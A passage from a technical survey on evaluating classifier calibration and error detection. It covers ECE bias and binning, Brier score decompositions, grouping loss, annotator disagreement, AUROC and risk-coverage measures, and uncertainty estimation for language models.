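The size of this bias depends on the model. At a confidence of 0.99, the expected gap in a bin of 250 predictions is only 0.005. So if two models are both perfectly calibrated, the more confident one will tend to have the lower ECE. Ashukha and colleagues give this difference in bias as one of their reasons for not comparing models by ECE.

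*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain et al., 2020) measured the bias in calibration error estimates by simulating models whose true calibration error was known, with confidences distributed like those of real networks. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. Detecting a true calibration error of 2 points took more than 10,000 test examples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points could be detected reliably.

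The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets have 10,000 images each. If a calibrated model makes that many predictions, all with confidence near 0.8 and spread evenly over 15 bins, the formula above gives an expected ECE of about 1.2 points. Noise can't explain the 16.5 points that Guo and colleagues measured for their ResNet on CIFAR-100. But it may explain much of the 1.3 points left after temperature scaling, so ECE rankings are least trustworthy among models that are already well calibrated.

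### How the bins change the result

Bins can also hide errors. Suppose half the predictions in the 0.8–1.0 bin have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and are right 88% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the gap is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.9 reveals a gap of 0.10 on each side.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can only understate the true calibration error. They also show that, for any choice of bins, the binned error can be zero while the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. They saw the effect in a real network, a recalibrated VGG16 on ImageNet, where 15 bins gave an error of about 2 points and finer bins gave at least twice that.

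The best number of bins depends on the size of the test set, because too few bins hide errors and too many add noise. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* quotes a 2022 review's warning that the fairly arbitrary choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", even unintentionally.

Calibration error also depends on where the bins are placed. Networks trained on CIFAR give most predictions a confidence close to 1, so with bins of equal width, most predictions fall into one bin and the rest are nearly empty. Adaptive bins avoid this because each holds the same number of predictions. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) ranked ten models per dataset under different settings. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.59 with adaptive bins and 0.37 with bins of equal width, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Adaptive bins therefore made the rankings more consistent,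 but they still changed considerably between settings.

The same paper proposed thresholded adaptive calibration error (TACE), which looks beyond the top class. For each class, the calculation has four steps:

1. Discard the predicted probabilities below a threshold. With 100 classes, most probabilities are close to zero and would otherwise swamp the result.
2. Sort the remaining probabilities into bins that hold equal numbers of examples.
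3. In each bin, compare the average predicted probability with the share of examples that belong to the class.
4. Average the gaps over bins and classes.

TACE fixes the crowded bins and accounts for the other classes, but the analyst must also choose a threshold. Ashukha and colleagues computed TACE for several ensembling methods with a VGG16 network on CIFAR-100, using the best temperature for each method. The ranking of the methods changed with both the number of bins and the threshold. They concluded that TACE is useful for examining one model but unreliable for comparing several.

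Rankings of methods by ECE do not always depend on the number of bins. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compared recalibration methods for networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. The methods ranked in the same order with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. One likely reason is that every image supplies many thousands of predictions, so even narrow bins are well filled. This check is easy to run, and a ranking deserves more trust if it stays the same when the number of bins changes.

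### Zero error without any knowledge

A model that has learned nothing can still have an ECE of zero, and more data and better bins would not fix this. The model in the first section always reported 0.5 for two equally common classes, so its confidence matched its accuracy exactly.

For the same reason, minimizing ECE is a dangerous way to fit a temperature. An infinite temperature gives every class the same probability, and if the classes are balanced, this reduces ECE to its minimum of zero.

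Some published comparisons rely on calibration error alone, though in less extreme cases than a model that always reports 0.5. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a 2022 result in favour of histogram binning, which sorts a class's predicted probabilities into bins and replaces each one with the share of calibration examples in its bin that belonged to the class. The 2022 study applied this method to each class separately, without making the corrected probabilities add up to one, and found that it had the lowest calibration error of all the methods tested. The study did not report accuracy or any proper score.

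Resin found that histogram binning reduced average accuracy across seven networks from 95.1% to 89.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.5% to 48.3% on CIFAR-100. The method replaces many different probabilities with a few values, which probably erased differences that had ranked the correct class first.

### Groups hidden in an average

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.8 on every input. It is right on all the inputs in one half of the data and on 60% of those in the other half. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is zero, even though its confidence is 20 points too low in the first half and 20 points too high in the second.

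Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine. If a calibrated model gives everyone in a group a 60% risk of cancer, about 60% of them have it. But the rate could be 100% in one half of the group and 20% in the other. A calibration curve would not show this difference, and a doctor who treated everyone in the group alike would misjudge the risk for both halves.

### Splitting the Brier score

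The Brier score penalizes both the uninformative model and the one with hidden groups, and the decomposition from the first section helps to show why. Let $A$ be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $s$ the confidence, $a(s)$ the accuracy among predictions with that confidence, and $\bar a$ the overall accuracy. Then

$$\mathbb E[(s-A)^2]=\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{base uncertainty}}-\underbrace{\mathbb E[(a(s)-\bar a)^2]}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[(s-a(s))^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

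The last term is the penalty that the first section called reliability. A model with the same confidence everywhere has a resolution of zero, however well that confidence matches its accuracy. (This version scores only whether the answer was right, so with two classes its values are half those of the full Brier score.)

The split shows how histogram binning affected the CIFAR-10 networks. The next table gives Resin's average scores, calculated from the full set of class probabilities and multiplied by 100. The last row shows smoothed isotonic regression, which uses a curve that never decreases to map the original probabilities to corrected ones, then makes the corrected probabilities add up to one.

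| Correction | Accuracy | Base uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 9 | 8.282 | 0.063 | 0.781 |
| Histogram binning | 89.0% | 9 | 7.177 | 0.009 | 1.832 |
| Smoothed isotonic regression | 95.0% | 9 | 8.283 | 0.047 | 0.764 |

Histogram binning improved calibration by 0.054, removing most of the miscalibration, but reduced resolution by 1.105. It ranks first by calibration error and last by Brier score. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested language models that grade other models' answers. They used the Brier score and log loss as their main measures and ECE as a secondary one, so that a constant, uninformative predictor could not look strong.

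Resolution alone cannot reveal hidden groups. It is zero for the model with accuracies of 100% and 60% in the two halves, but it would also be zero if every input were equally hard and the model had an 80% chance of being right on each. Confidence is misleading in the first case and exactly right in the second. Telling them apart requires $q$, the true chance that the model is right on a particular input:

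$$\mathbb E[(s-A)^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb E[(s-a(s))^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[(a(s)-q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[q(1-q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

Grouping loss measures how much the true chances vary among inputs that receive the same confidence. The following models all have an ECE of zero:

| Confidence | True chance of being right | Resolution | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
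|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 0.9 on one half, 0.1 on the other | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 throughout | 1.0 on one half, 0.6 on the other | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 on one half, 0.6 on the other | the same as the confidence | 0.04 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 throughout | 0.8 on every input | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The first row is based on an example in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026). The paper derives the same split for every proper scoring rule, including the log-likelihood, and shows what recalibration can repair. Any correction that uses only the model's output, such as temperature scaling, can reduce miscalibration but can't directly reduce grouping loss. If two patients receive the same probabilities, their corrected probabilities will also be the same. Telling the patients apart requires a model that retains more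 information about each one.

### Estimators that correct for noise or avoid bins

Debiased estimators, one of several methods meant to estimate the true calibration error more accurately, subtract the gap that chance alone would produce. A version from weather forecasting subtracts $a(1-a)/(n_m-1)$ from the squared gap in a bin with $n_m$ examples and accuracy $a$. If a model with confidence 0.8 gets 18 of 25 examples right, the squared gap is 0.0064 and the correction is 0.0084, so the result is −0.0020. Individual results can be negative, but for a calibrated model they average zero.

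For absolute gaps, *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes a correction that uses simulation. The analyst treats the observed accuracy in each bin as if it were the true one, simulates how much random variation would enlarge the gap on average, and subtracts that amount. Neither version of the correction detects errors that cancel within a bin.

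Roelofs and colleagues proposed a method that chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with a few bins that hold equal numbers of predictions and adds more as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. They then used calibration error to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten networks. Standard ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three networks, and the new measure did so for seven. In their simulations, however, the debiased estimator was more accurate for perfectly calibrated models and the new one for miscalibrated models, so choosing the better estimator requires already knowing whether the model is calibrated.

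Kernel estimators replace bins with weighted averages that give the most weight to predictions with similar confidences. The analyst has to choose the bandwidth, which determines how close confidences must be to carry much weight. In the simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, one kernel estimator had the smallest bias of any estimator for perfectly calibrated models but by far the largest for realistic ones. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) smooths the results by adding random noise to the logits, and notes that choosing the amount of noise is much like choosing a bandwidth.

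SmoothECE removes the need to choose bins. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), it smooths the difference between outcome and confidence, and sets the bandwidth equal to the resulting calibration error. But smoothing does not make the metric better at detecting an uninformative model. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found SmoothECE plots hard to use for comparing histogram binning with isotonic regression, because the plots do not show how informative the predictions remain after recalibration.

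A newer approach treats estimating calibration error as a prediction task. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) fit a flexible correction to the model's probabilities on one part of the test data and measure how much it improves predictions on the rest. If the model is already calibrated, there is nothing to improve. On average, the estimate never exceeds the true calibration error, so a clearly positive value is good evidence of miscalibration. In their benchmark, the method was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-class problems and the most accurate of five for problems with more classes. The estimate can be too low if the correction fits badly, and comparisons between models are unfair if the correction fits one better than another. Berta and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator of calibration error exists, even in the simplest setting.

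All these methods estimate the same quantity as ECE, or a closely related one. Even a perfect estimator would report zero calibration error for the model that always answers 0.5.

### Looking for hidden groups

Measuring grouping loss is harder, because nobody knows the true chance of being right on a single input. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound for it. They put predictions with similar confidence into bins, then use a decision tree to divide each bin into regions based on the features that the network computes just before its output. On separate data, they compare the accuracies of the regions. If confidence is about 0.7 in two regions but accuracy is 60% in one and 80% in the other, the model is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, even though it may look calibrated on average. They then subtract the differences that chance and the width of the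 bins would produce.

They applied this to 15 vision networks trained on ImageNet. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which depicts the same kinds of objects in forms such as paintings, toys and tattoos, and recalibration did not remove it. On ordinary ImageNet photographs they found little or none. A language model that sorted questions by topic also had grouping loss on topics it had not been trained on, but they found no evidence of any on familiar topics.

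These results count in favour of in-domain calibration, since the averages seem to hide less on familiar data. But the method gives only a lower bound, so a value near zero may mean either that there are no hidden groups or that the decision tree missed them. A hospital worried about a particular group of patients can check calibration for that group directly if it has enough labelled cases.

### When annotators disagree about the right answer

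So far, every example has had one correct label. In many datasets, that label is a majority vote. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators think a blurry photograph shows a cat and 30 think it shows a dog, so the recorded label is "cat". On photographs like this one, a model that gives cat a probability of 0.95 looks slightly underconfident when scored against the majority label, which is always "cat". The same model is overconfident by 25 points when scored against a randomly chosen annotator's answer, which is "cat" 70% of the time.

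Proper scoring rules do not solve this problem. They reward a model for matching the distribution of the labels used for scoring, and majority voting turns a 70–30 split among annotators into 100–0.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measures how much the choice of reference matters for temperature scaling. It uses CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and ChaosNLI, which has 100 judgments per sentence pair on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each model, Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the annotators' distributions, then scored the predictions from both by their squared distance from the annotators' distributions on new examples.

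The temperature fitted to single labels did worse in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The difference was only 0.002 to 0.003 for images but 0.045 to 0.134 for sentence pairs. Matching the annotators always required a higher temperature, about 1.3 times as high for images and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for sentence pairs. The models were small, with at most 340 million parameters, and their accuracy on one of the two ChaosNLI subsets was only 50–53%.

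The language results probably overstate the effect of the reference. In five of the six language comparisons, the temperature fitted to the annotators' distributions also gave a better ECE against the majority labels. In one case, ECE fell from 24.1 to 4.1 points. A temperature fitted to single labels should not give a much worse ECE on single labels unless the fitting examples differed from the test examples. Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different sets of examples.

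Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, made a cleaner comparison by fitting both temperatures on the same examples. The table gives ECE in points, measured against a randomly drawn annotator's answer.

| Model and dataset | No correction | Temperature fitted to majority labels | Temperature fitted to annotators' distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10H | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
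| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10H | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| RoBERTa-Large, ChaosNLI | 27.8 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| DeBERTa-v3, ChaosNLI | 36.0 | 11.6 | 3.5 |

Ordinary temperature scaling helped in all four cases, and helped greatly for language, but it left most models several points more miscalibrated than necessary. On ChaosNLI, changing the reference improved the squared distance by about 0.02, well below Dogah's figures.

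Temperature scaling can also worsen calibration to annotators' answers while improving the usual score, which is measured against majority labels. In a simulated dataset where annotators split 70–30 on one group of inputs, Tao and colleagues found that fitting a temperature to majority labels reduced ECE against those labels from 3.3 to 1.1 points but raised ECE against the annotators' answers from 6.3 to 9.6.

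A model designed to reproduce disagreement among annotators may do worse on the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE). In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), a method trained on annotators' distributions had an ECE of 19.3 points against majority labels, while the best baseline had 6.1. The paper attributes the higher error to predictions that follow the spread of opinion. That may be right, but a badly calibrated model could have the same ECE, so testing the explanation requires comparing the predictions directly with the annotators' answers.

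Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that measuring calibration against the majority label makes little theoretical sense for tasks with inherent disagreement. They propose comparing the model with the annotators on each example, including how they rank the classes and how much they disagree. Many projects can realistically collect only about five labels per example, which gives a rough estimate of that disagreement. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of severity ratings for online bullying, notes that even a model that correctly predicted how all annotators would split could not exactly match five sampled labels.

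Fitting a temperature takes far fewer labels. Tao and colleagues got nearly the same results with one randomly chosen annotation per example as with the full distributions. If 30% of annotators say "dog" on a certain kind of image, about 30% of the randomly chosen labels for such images will also be "dog", so the dataset as a whole still reflects the disagreement. Many projects collect several labels per example and keep only the most common one. They could also keep one at random for calibration without collecting any more labels.

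Whether the annotators' spread is the right reference depends on the task. There may be no answer to whether a comment is offensive beyond what people think of it, so a model that reports a 70–30 split gives the user accurate information. But the blurry photograph shows a particular animal, in this case a cat, and 30 votes for "dog" do not mean it had a 30% chance of being a dog. Similarly, a biopsy can settle whether a skin lesion is malignant. Disagreement among dermatologists shows that the image is hard to read, but the patient needs to know how often lesions like this one turn out to be malignant.

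## How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

People who rely on a model often want to know which of its answers are wrong. Calibration isn't enough to identify them, since a model with the same confidence on every input can be perfectly calibrated.

A badly calibrated model can separate right answers from wrong ones much better than a well-calibrated one. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that predicts whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. It is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 on every right answer and 0.4 on every wrong one. Its ECE is 40 points, but an investor who ignored predictions with confidence below 0.5 would never act on a wrong one.

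### Rescaling confidence without reordering it

How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Temperature scaling can't change that order in a two-class model, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same number leaves the larger gaps larger. Temperature scaling can therefore correct a two-class model's calibration without making its errors any easier to find.

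When there are more than two classes, temperature scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) compares an image whose class probabilities are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 with one whose probabilities are 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22. The first image has the higher confidence, but at a temperature of 0.5 the confidences become 0.70 and 0.75, which reverses the order. This happens because lowering the temperature makes confidence depend more on the second-highest probability, which is much closer to the highest in the first image. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) states that temperature scaling preserves the order of confidences, but this is guaranteed only for two classes.

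Temperature scaling usually has a modest effect on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that it usually improved the ranking, mainly in models whose fitted temperature was below 1. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) reports fitting temperatures to three networks on CIFAR-100. Calibration error fell each time, but the ranking hardly changed. Some other corrections make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives many inputs the same confidence score.

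### AUROC for error detection

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For error detection, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P\bigl(s_{\text{wrong}}<s_{\text{right}}\bigr)+\tfrac12\,P\bigl(s_{\text{wrong}}=s_{\text{right}}\bigr)$$

Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and two wrong ones with 0.80 and 0.60. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Confidence unrelated to correctness gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

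Ashukha and colleagues argue that this number is not comparable between models. Each model makes its own mistakes, so each has its own set of errors to detect, and one set may be much easier to detect than another. (Detecting inputs from unknown classes avoids this problem, because the same inputs count as unknown for every model.)

Suppose models A and B classify the same 1,000 inputs. A makes 100 errors. Fifty have lower confidence than every right answer, and the other 50 are spread evenly in confidence among the right answers. Measured against the right answers, AUROC is 1 for the first group of errors and 0.5 for the second, so A's overall AUROC is the average, 0.75. B gets the 50 inputs in the first group right but makes the same errors as A on the second group. Those errors are spread evenly in confidence among B's 950 right answers, so its AUROC is 0.5.

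| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 50 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy on the most confident 50% of inputs | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy on the most confident 95% | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy on all inputs | 90.0% | 95.0% |

B is more accurate however many inputs the user lets it decline. A has the better AUROC only because it makes 50 extra mistakes that are easy to detect. B's lead at lower coverage depends on how it ranks its answers by confidence. If the 50 corrected answers had kept the lowest confidences, B's AUROC would be 0.47, and it would tie with A on the most confident 95% of inputs and lead only when it answered more than that.

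*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar reversal. ConfidNet trains an extra component to predict the probability that a classifier gives to the true class. It had a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout made the classifier more accurate. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the error rate with dropout was slightly lower on CIFAR-10 (0.52% against 0.53%) and clearly lower on CIFAR-100 (6.7% against 7.3%).

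Galil and colleagues defend AUROC against the criticism that it rewards inaccuracy. An earlier paper had shown that changing a model's least confident right answers to wrong ones, without changing their confidences, raised AUROC. Galil and colleagues reply that a real model's confidence would change along with its answer, and that the altered model's confidence scores are in fact a better guide to which of its answers are wrong. Across their 523 classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03.

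That figure is good evidence that AUROC doesn't systematically favour inaccurate models, but a particular comparison can still be unfair. Within families of similar designs, the correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative. It was 0.84 among 31 vision transformers and −0.68 among 28 networks of a related design called XCiT. AUROC is safest for comparing several confidence scores computed from one network, because the errors are then the same for every score.

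### Curves of accuracy and coverage

An accuracy-confidence curve plots a model's accuracy on inputs where its confidence exceeds a threshold, as the threshold varies. Ashukha and colleagues object that the curve depends on the temperature. Suppose two copies of a two-class network differ only in temperature, which is 1 for the first copy and 2 for the second. At a threshold of 0.9, the second copy is scored only on inputs where the first copy's confidence exceeds 0.988. The second copy will therefore usually have higher accuracy than the first at that threshold, although both rank the inputs by confidence in the same order.

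An accuracy-rejection curve avoids most of this problem by fixing the share of inputs that the model declines. Both copies then answer the same inputs and have the same curve. A risk-coverage curve gives the same information by plotting the error rate among the answered inputs, called the selective risk, against coverage, the share of inputs answered.

These curves can reveal differences that overall accuracy does not show. Galil and colleagues compared EfficientNet-V2-XL with a vision transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM, on ImageNet. EfficientNet was more accurate overall, but no confidence threshold raised its accuracy above 95%. The transformer exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. Of the two, a user who needed accuracy above 95% would have to choose the transformer.

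### How the areas mix accuracy with ranking

Researchers often reduce a risk-coverage curve to the area under it, the AURC, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better, and a model can achieve it by making fewer errors or by giving its errors lower confidence. If its confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, the selective risk is the same at every coverage, so the AURC equals the overall error rate.

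Excess AURC is meant to measure only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, so it subtracts the AURC that a perfect ranking would achieve at the same accuracy. Galil and colleagues show that accuracy still affects it. Two models that assign the same confidence to every input can't rank their answers at all, but if one is right 20% of the time and the other 80%, their excess AURCs are about 0.32 and 0.18.

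Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a different area, the AUGRC. At each coverage, they divide the number of wrong answers by the number of all inputs, including those the model declined. The average over all coverages depends only on the accuracy $a$ and the AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

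Improving either one while the other stays fixed always improves the score. The next table applies the four measures to models A and B.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.50 | A |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.0487 | 0.0487 | nearly tied |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.0538 | 0.0500 | B |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.0275 | 0.0250 | B |

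AURC and AUGRC can also disagree, because AURC gives much more weight to very confident errors. If the most confident answer out of 1,000 is wrong, it raises the selective risk at every coverage, especially when the model answers only a few inputs. This error adds about 0.0075 to the AURC, eleven times as much as an error in the middle of the ranking would, but only twice as much as that middle error would to the AUGRC.

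In a CIFAR-10 comparison by Traub and colleagues, the method with better accuracy and AUROC had the worse AURC. This was mainly because of four very confident errors out of 446. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets. Several of the same researchers had recommended AURC as the main measure two years earlier.

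The extra weight on confident errors can be useful. For example, errors among a model's most confident tenth of answers matter a lot to someone who will use only those answers. A user who already knows what accuracy or coverage they need learns more from the matching point on the curve than from any area under it.

### How strongly confidence tracks error

On in-domain data, confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Galil and colleagues tested classifiers on ImageNet and found AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.88, with a median of 0.85. At the median, a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 85% of the time. The table gives results from Jaeger and colleagues for plain softmax confidence on six in-domain test sets, with a small convolutional network and a vision transformer.

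| Test images | Convolutional network: accuracy | AUROC | Vision transformer: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals (iWildCam) | 76% | 0.88 | 62% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet photographs in broad classes (BREEDS) | 91% | 0.92 | 98% | 0.94 |
| Tissue samples (CAMELYON) | 94% | 0.89 | 98% | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73% | 0.87 | 92% | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 0.94 | 99% | 0.95 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96% | 0.93 | 97% | 0.88 |

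On house numbers, the transformer was more accurate but had the lower AUROC. The lower AUROC doesn't necessarily mean its confidence was less useful, because the two networks made different errors.

Declining uncertain inputs can reduce errors substantially. A small network with an accuracy of about 95% on CIFAR-10 reached 99.5% on the 80% of images it was most confident about. On the harder ImageNet, the best vision transformer that Galil and colleagues tested reached 99% accuracy on its most confident 47% of predictions. No other type of network reached 99% on more than 30%.

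Newer kinds of models show a similar pattern. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash model 300 multiple-choice questions about videos and had it state its confidence. Its error rate was 23.6% when it answered nearly every question. Raising the confidence required to answer until the model answered only 63.7% of the questions cut the error rate to 9.4%. These figures imply that the higher threshold removed about 52 wrong answers, roughly three quarters of the errors, along with about 53 right ones.

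### Whether elaborate methods beat softmax confidence

Softmax confidence requires no extra computation, so it is the natural baseline. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with methods from several research fields that had rarely tested their work against one another's. None of these methods beat the softmax baselines, computed with or without Monte Carlo dropout, across the full range of in-domain and shifted data.

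There were exceptions on individual in-domain datasets. Deep Gamblers trains a classifier with an extra option to abstain instead of predicting a class, and uses that option to measure uncertainty. On the tissue samples, it reduced the convolutional network's average selective risk from 1.0% to 0.4%. But on the wild animals, the risk was 10.1% with Deep Gamblers and 6.2% with softmax confidence. A team could test such a method on its own data, but success on one dataset is weak evidence that the method will help on another.

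Results for Monte Carlo dropout are mixed. Jaeger and colleagues averaged softmax probabilities over 50 passes, which improved the AURC of their convolutional networks on all six in-domain datasets. Galil and colleagues used the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread over the classes. With 30 passes, AUROC fell by 0.007 to 0.023 in all 11 networks they tested. The two studies used different networks and confidence scores, and AURC also improves when accuracy does.

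Rounding can make softmax confidence look worse than it is. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, which is too few to distinguish 0.999999999 from 1. Very confident answers then become tied and can't be ranked. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.86 with 32 bits and 0.95 with 64. A new method could appear much better than softmax confidence only because its scores avoid this rounding.

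Later work has mostly confirmed that the baseline is strong. *ShiftGuard* (2026) notes that large comparisons keep finding simple confidence scores hard to beat when classifiers are well trained. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared softmax confidence with 18 alternatives. Only one alternative had a higher average AUROC on any of the three ImageNet networks they report in most detail, and its lead was 0.0002. These averages come from shifted images, so they don't directly measure in-domain performance.

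Shin and Kim explain that many alternatives to softmax confidence add little because they measure how close an image's features are to those of each class, which mostly repeats information that already determines the softmax confidence. Shin and Kim therefore remove the directions in which the features vary most and measure how unusual the remainder is for the predicted class. Combining this measure with softmax confidence improved the average AUROC by 0.001 to 0.009, with the largest gain for networks whose softmax confidence ranked in-domain errors poorly.

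Changing the network can help more than changing the score. In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Rabanser and Papernot, ensembles of five networks came closest to a perfect ranking. In *What classifiers know what they don't?*, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) had earlier tested eight training methods at ImageNet scale. Ensembles and MIMO, which trains one network to make several predictions at once, performed best. These results are consistent with softmax confidence being a strong score, since an ensemble's confidence is usually the largest of its averaged softmax probabilities. Galil and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's probabilities, improved AUROC more than the other training techniques they examined.

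### How the judge of correctness changes AUROC

Every measure in this section requires knowing which answers are right. This is simple for image classification and multiple-choice questions, but a language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways. Researchers therefore often use an automatic judge, and its mistakes change the measured AUROC.

ROUGE-L, a common measure for judging correctness, scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that the work that introduced semantic entropy, a popular uncertainty measure, counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.3. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", the usual version of the score is 0.29, so the answer counts as wrong. If the reference is "It opened in May 1889" and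 the model answers "It opened in May 1899", the score is 0.8, so the answer counts as correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would fix the first mistake but not the second.

Even random mistakes can have a large effect. Let $\alpha$ be the share of right answers among those the judge marks wrong, and $\beta$ the share of wrong answers among those it marks right. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to confidence, then

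$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=\tfrac12+(1-\alpha-\beta)\bigl(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-\tfrac12\bigr)$$

Suppose a model gives 800 right and 200 wrong answers, and the judge mislabels 10% of each. The judge marks 260 answers wrong, but 80 of those are right, so $\alpha$ is 0.31. Among the 740 it marks right, 20 are wrong, so $\beta$ is 0.03. A true AUROC of 0.90 then becomes a measured AUROC of 0.77.

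Random mistakes in grading answers bring every method's AUROC closer to 0.5 by the same proportion, so they don't change the expected ranking, but mistakes related to confidence can. For example, word overlap tends to penalize long answers, and the probability of a whole answer usually falls as it gets longer. An uncertainty score based on that probability would then seem better at detecting errors than it is, because it is partly detecting length.

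Chen and colleagues reproduce results from a 2025 study in which the ranking of uncertainty methods changed with the threshold for counting an answer as correct. Many researchers now use another language model to judge correctness. This handles differences in wording better than counting shared words, but Chen and colleagues warn that such judges are also noisy and biased. If the judge is prone to the same error as the model it is judging, it may mark a confident wrong answer as right, which would make the confidence scores look more reliable than they are.

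Chen and colleagues recommend testing methods first on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programs it can run or mathematics problems with a fixed answer. For other tasks, researchers could check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand and report whether the ranking of methods holds at several thresholds.

### Consistency and correctness in language models

Chen and colleagues also argue that most uncertainty methods for language models measure only how consistent a model's outputs are. Semantic entropy is their clearest example. It works in three steps:

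1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, using a second model that judges whether one sentence implies another.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where $p_i$ is the share of probability in group $i$:

$$U=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

If ten equally weighted answers split by meaning into groups of five, three and two, the entropy is 1.03. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. A model that repeats the same false answer ten times therefore gets the lowest possible uncertainty, just as it would for repeating a true one. Chen and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind are a form of clustering, which can group similar answers but can't establish which group is true.

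The argument has also been extended to methods that ask a model whether its own answer is true and use the probability it gives to "True", but the case there is weaker. The evidence is a plot in which the model's internal states form separate clusters for high and low probabilities of "True". But the model computes that probability from its internal states, so some separation would be expected whether or not the probability tracks the truth.

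Chen and colleagues also compared which questions three methods rated most uncertain. If each method had flagged 100 questions, one pair of methods would have shared only about 15, and the most similar pair about 37. The methods therefore can't be interchangeable measures of one property, though all three could still miss the same consistent errors.

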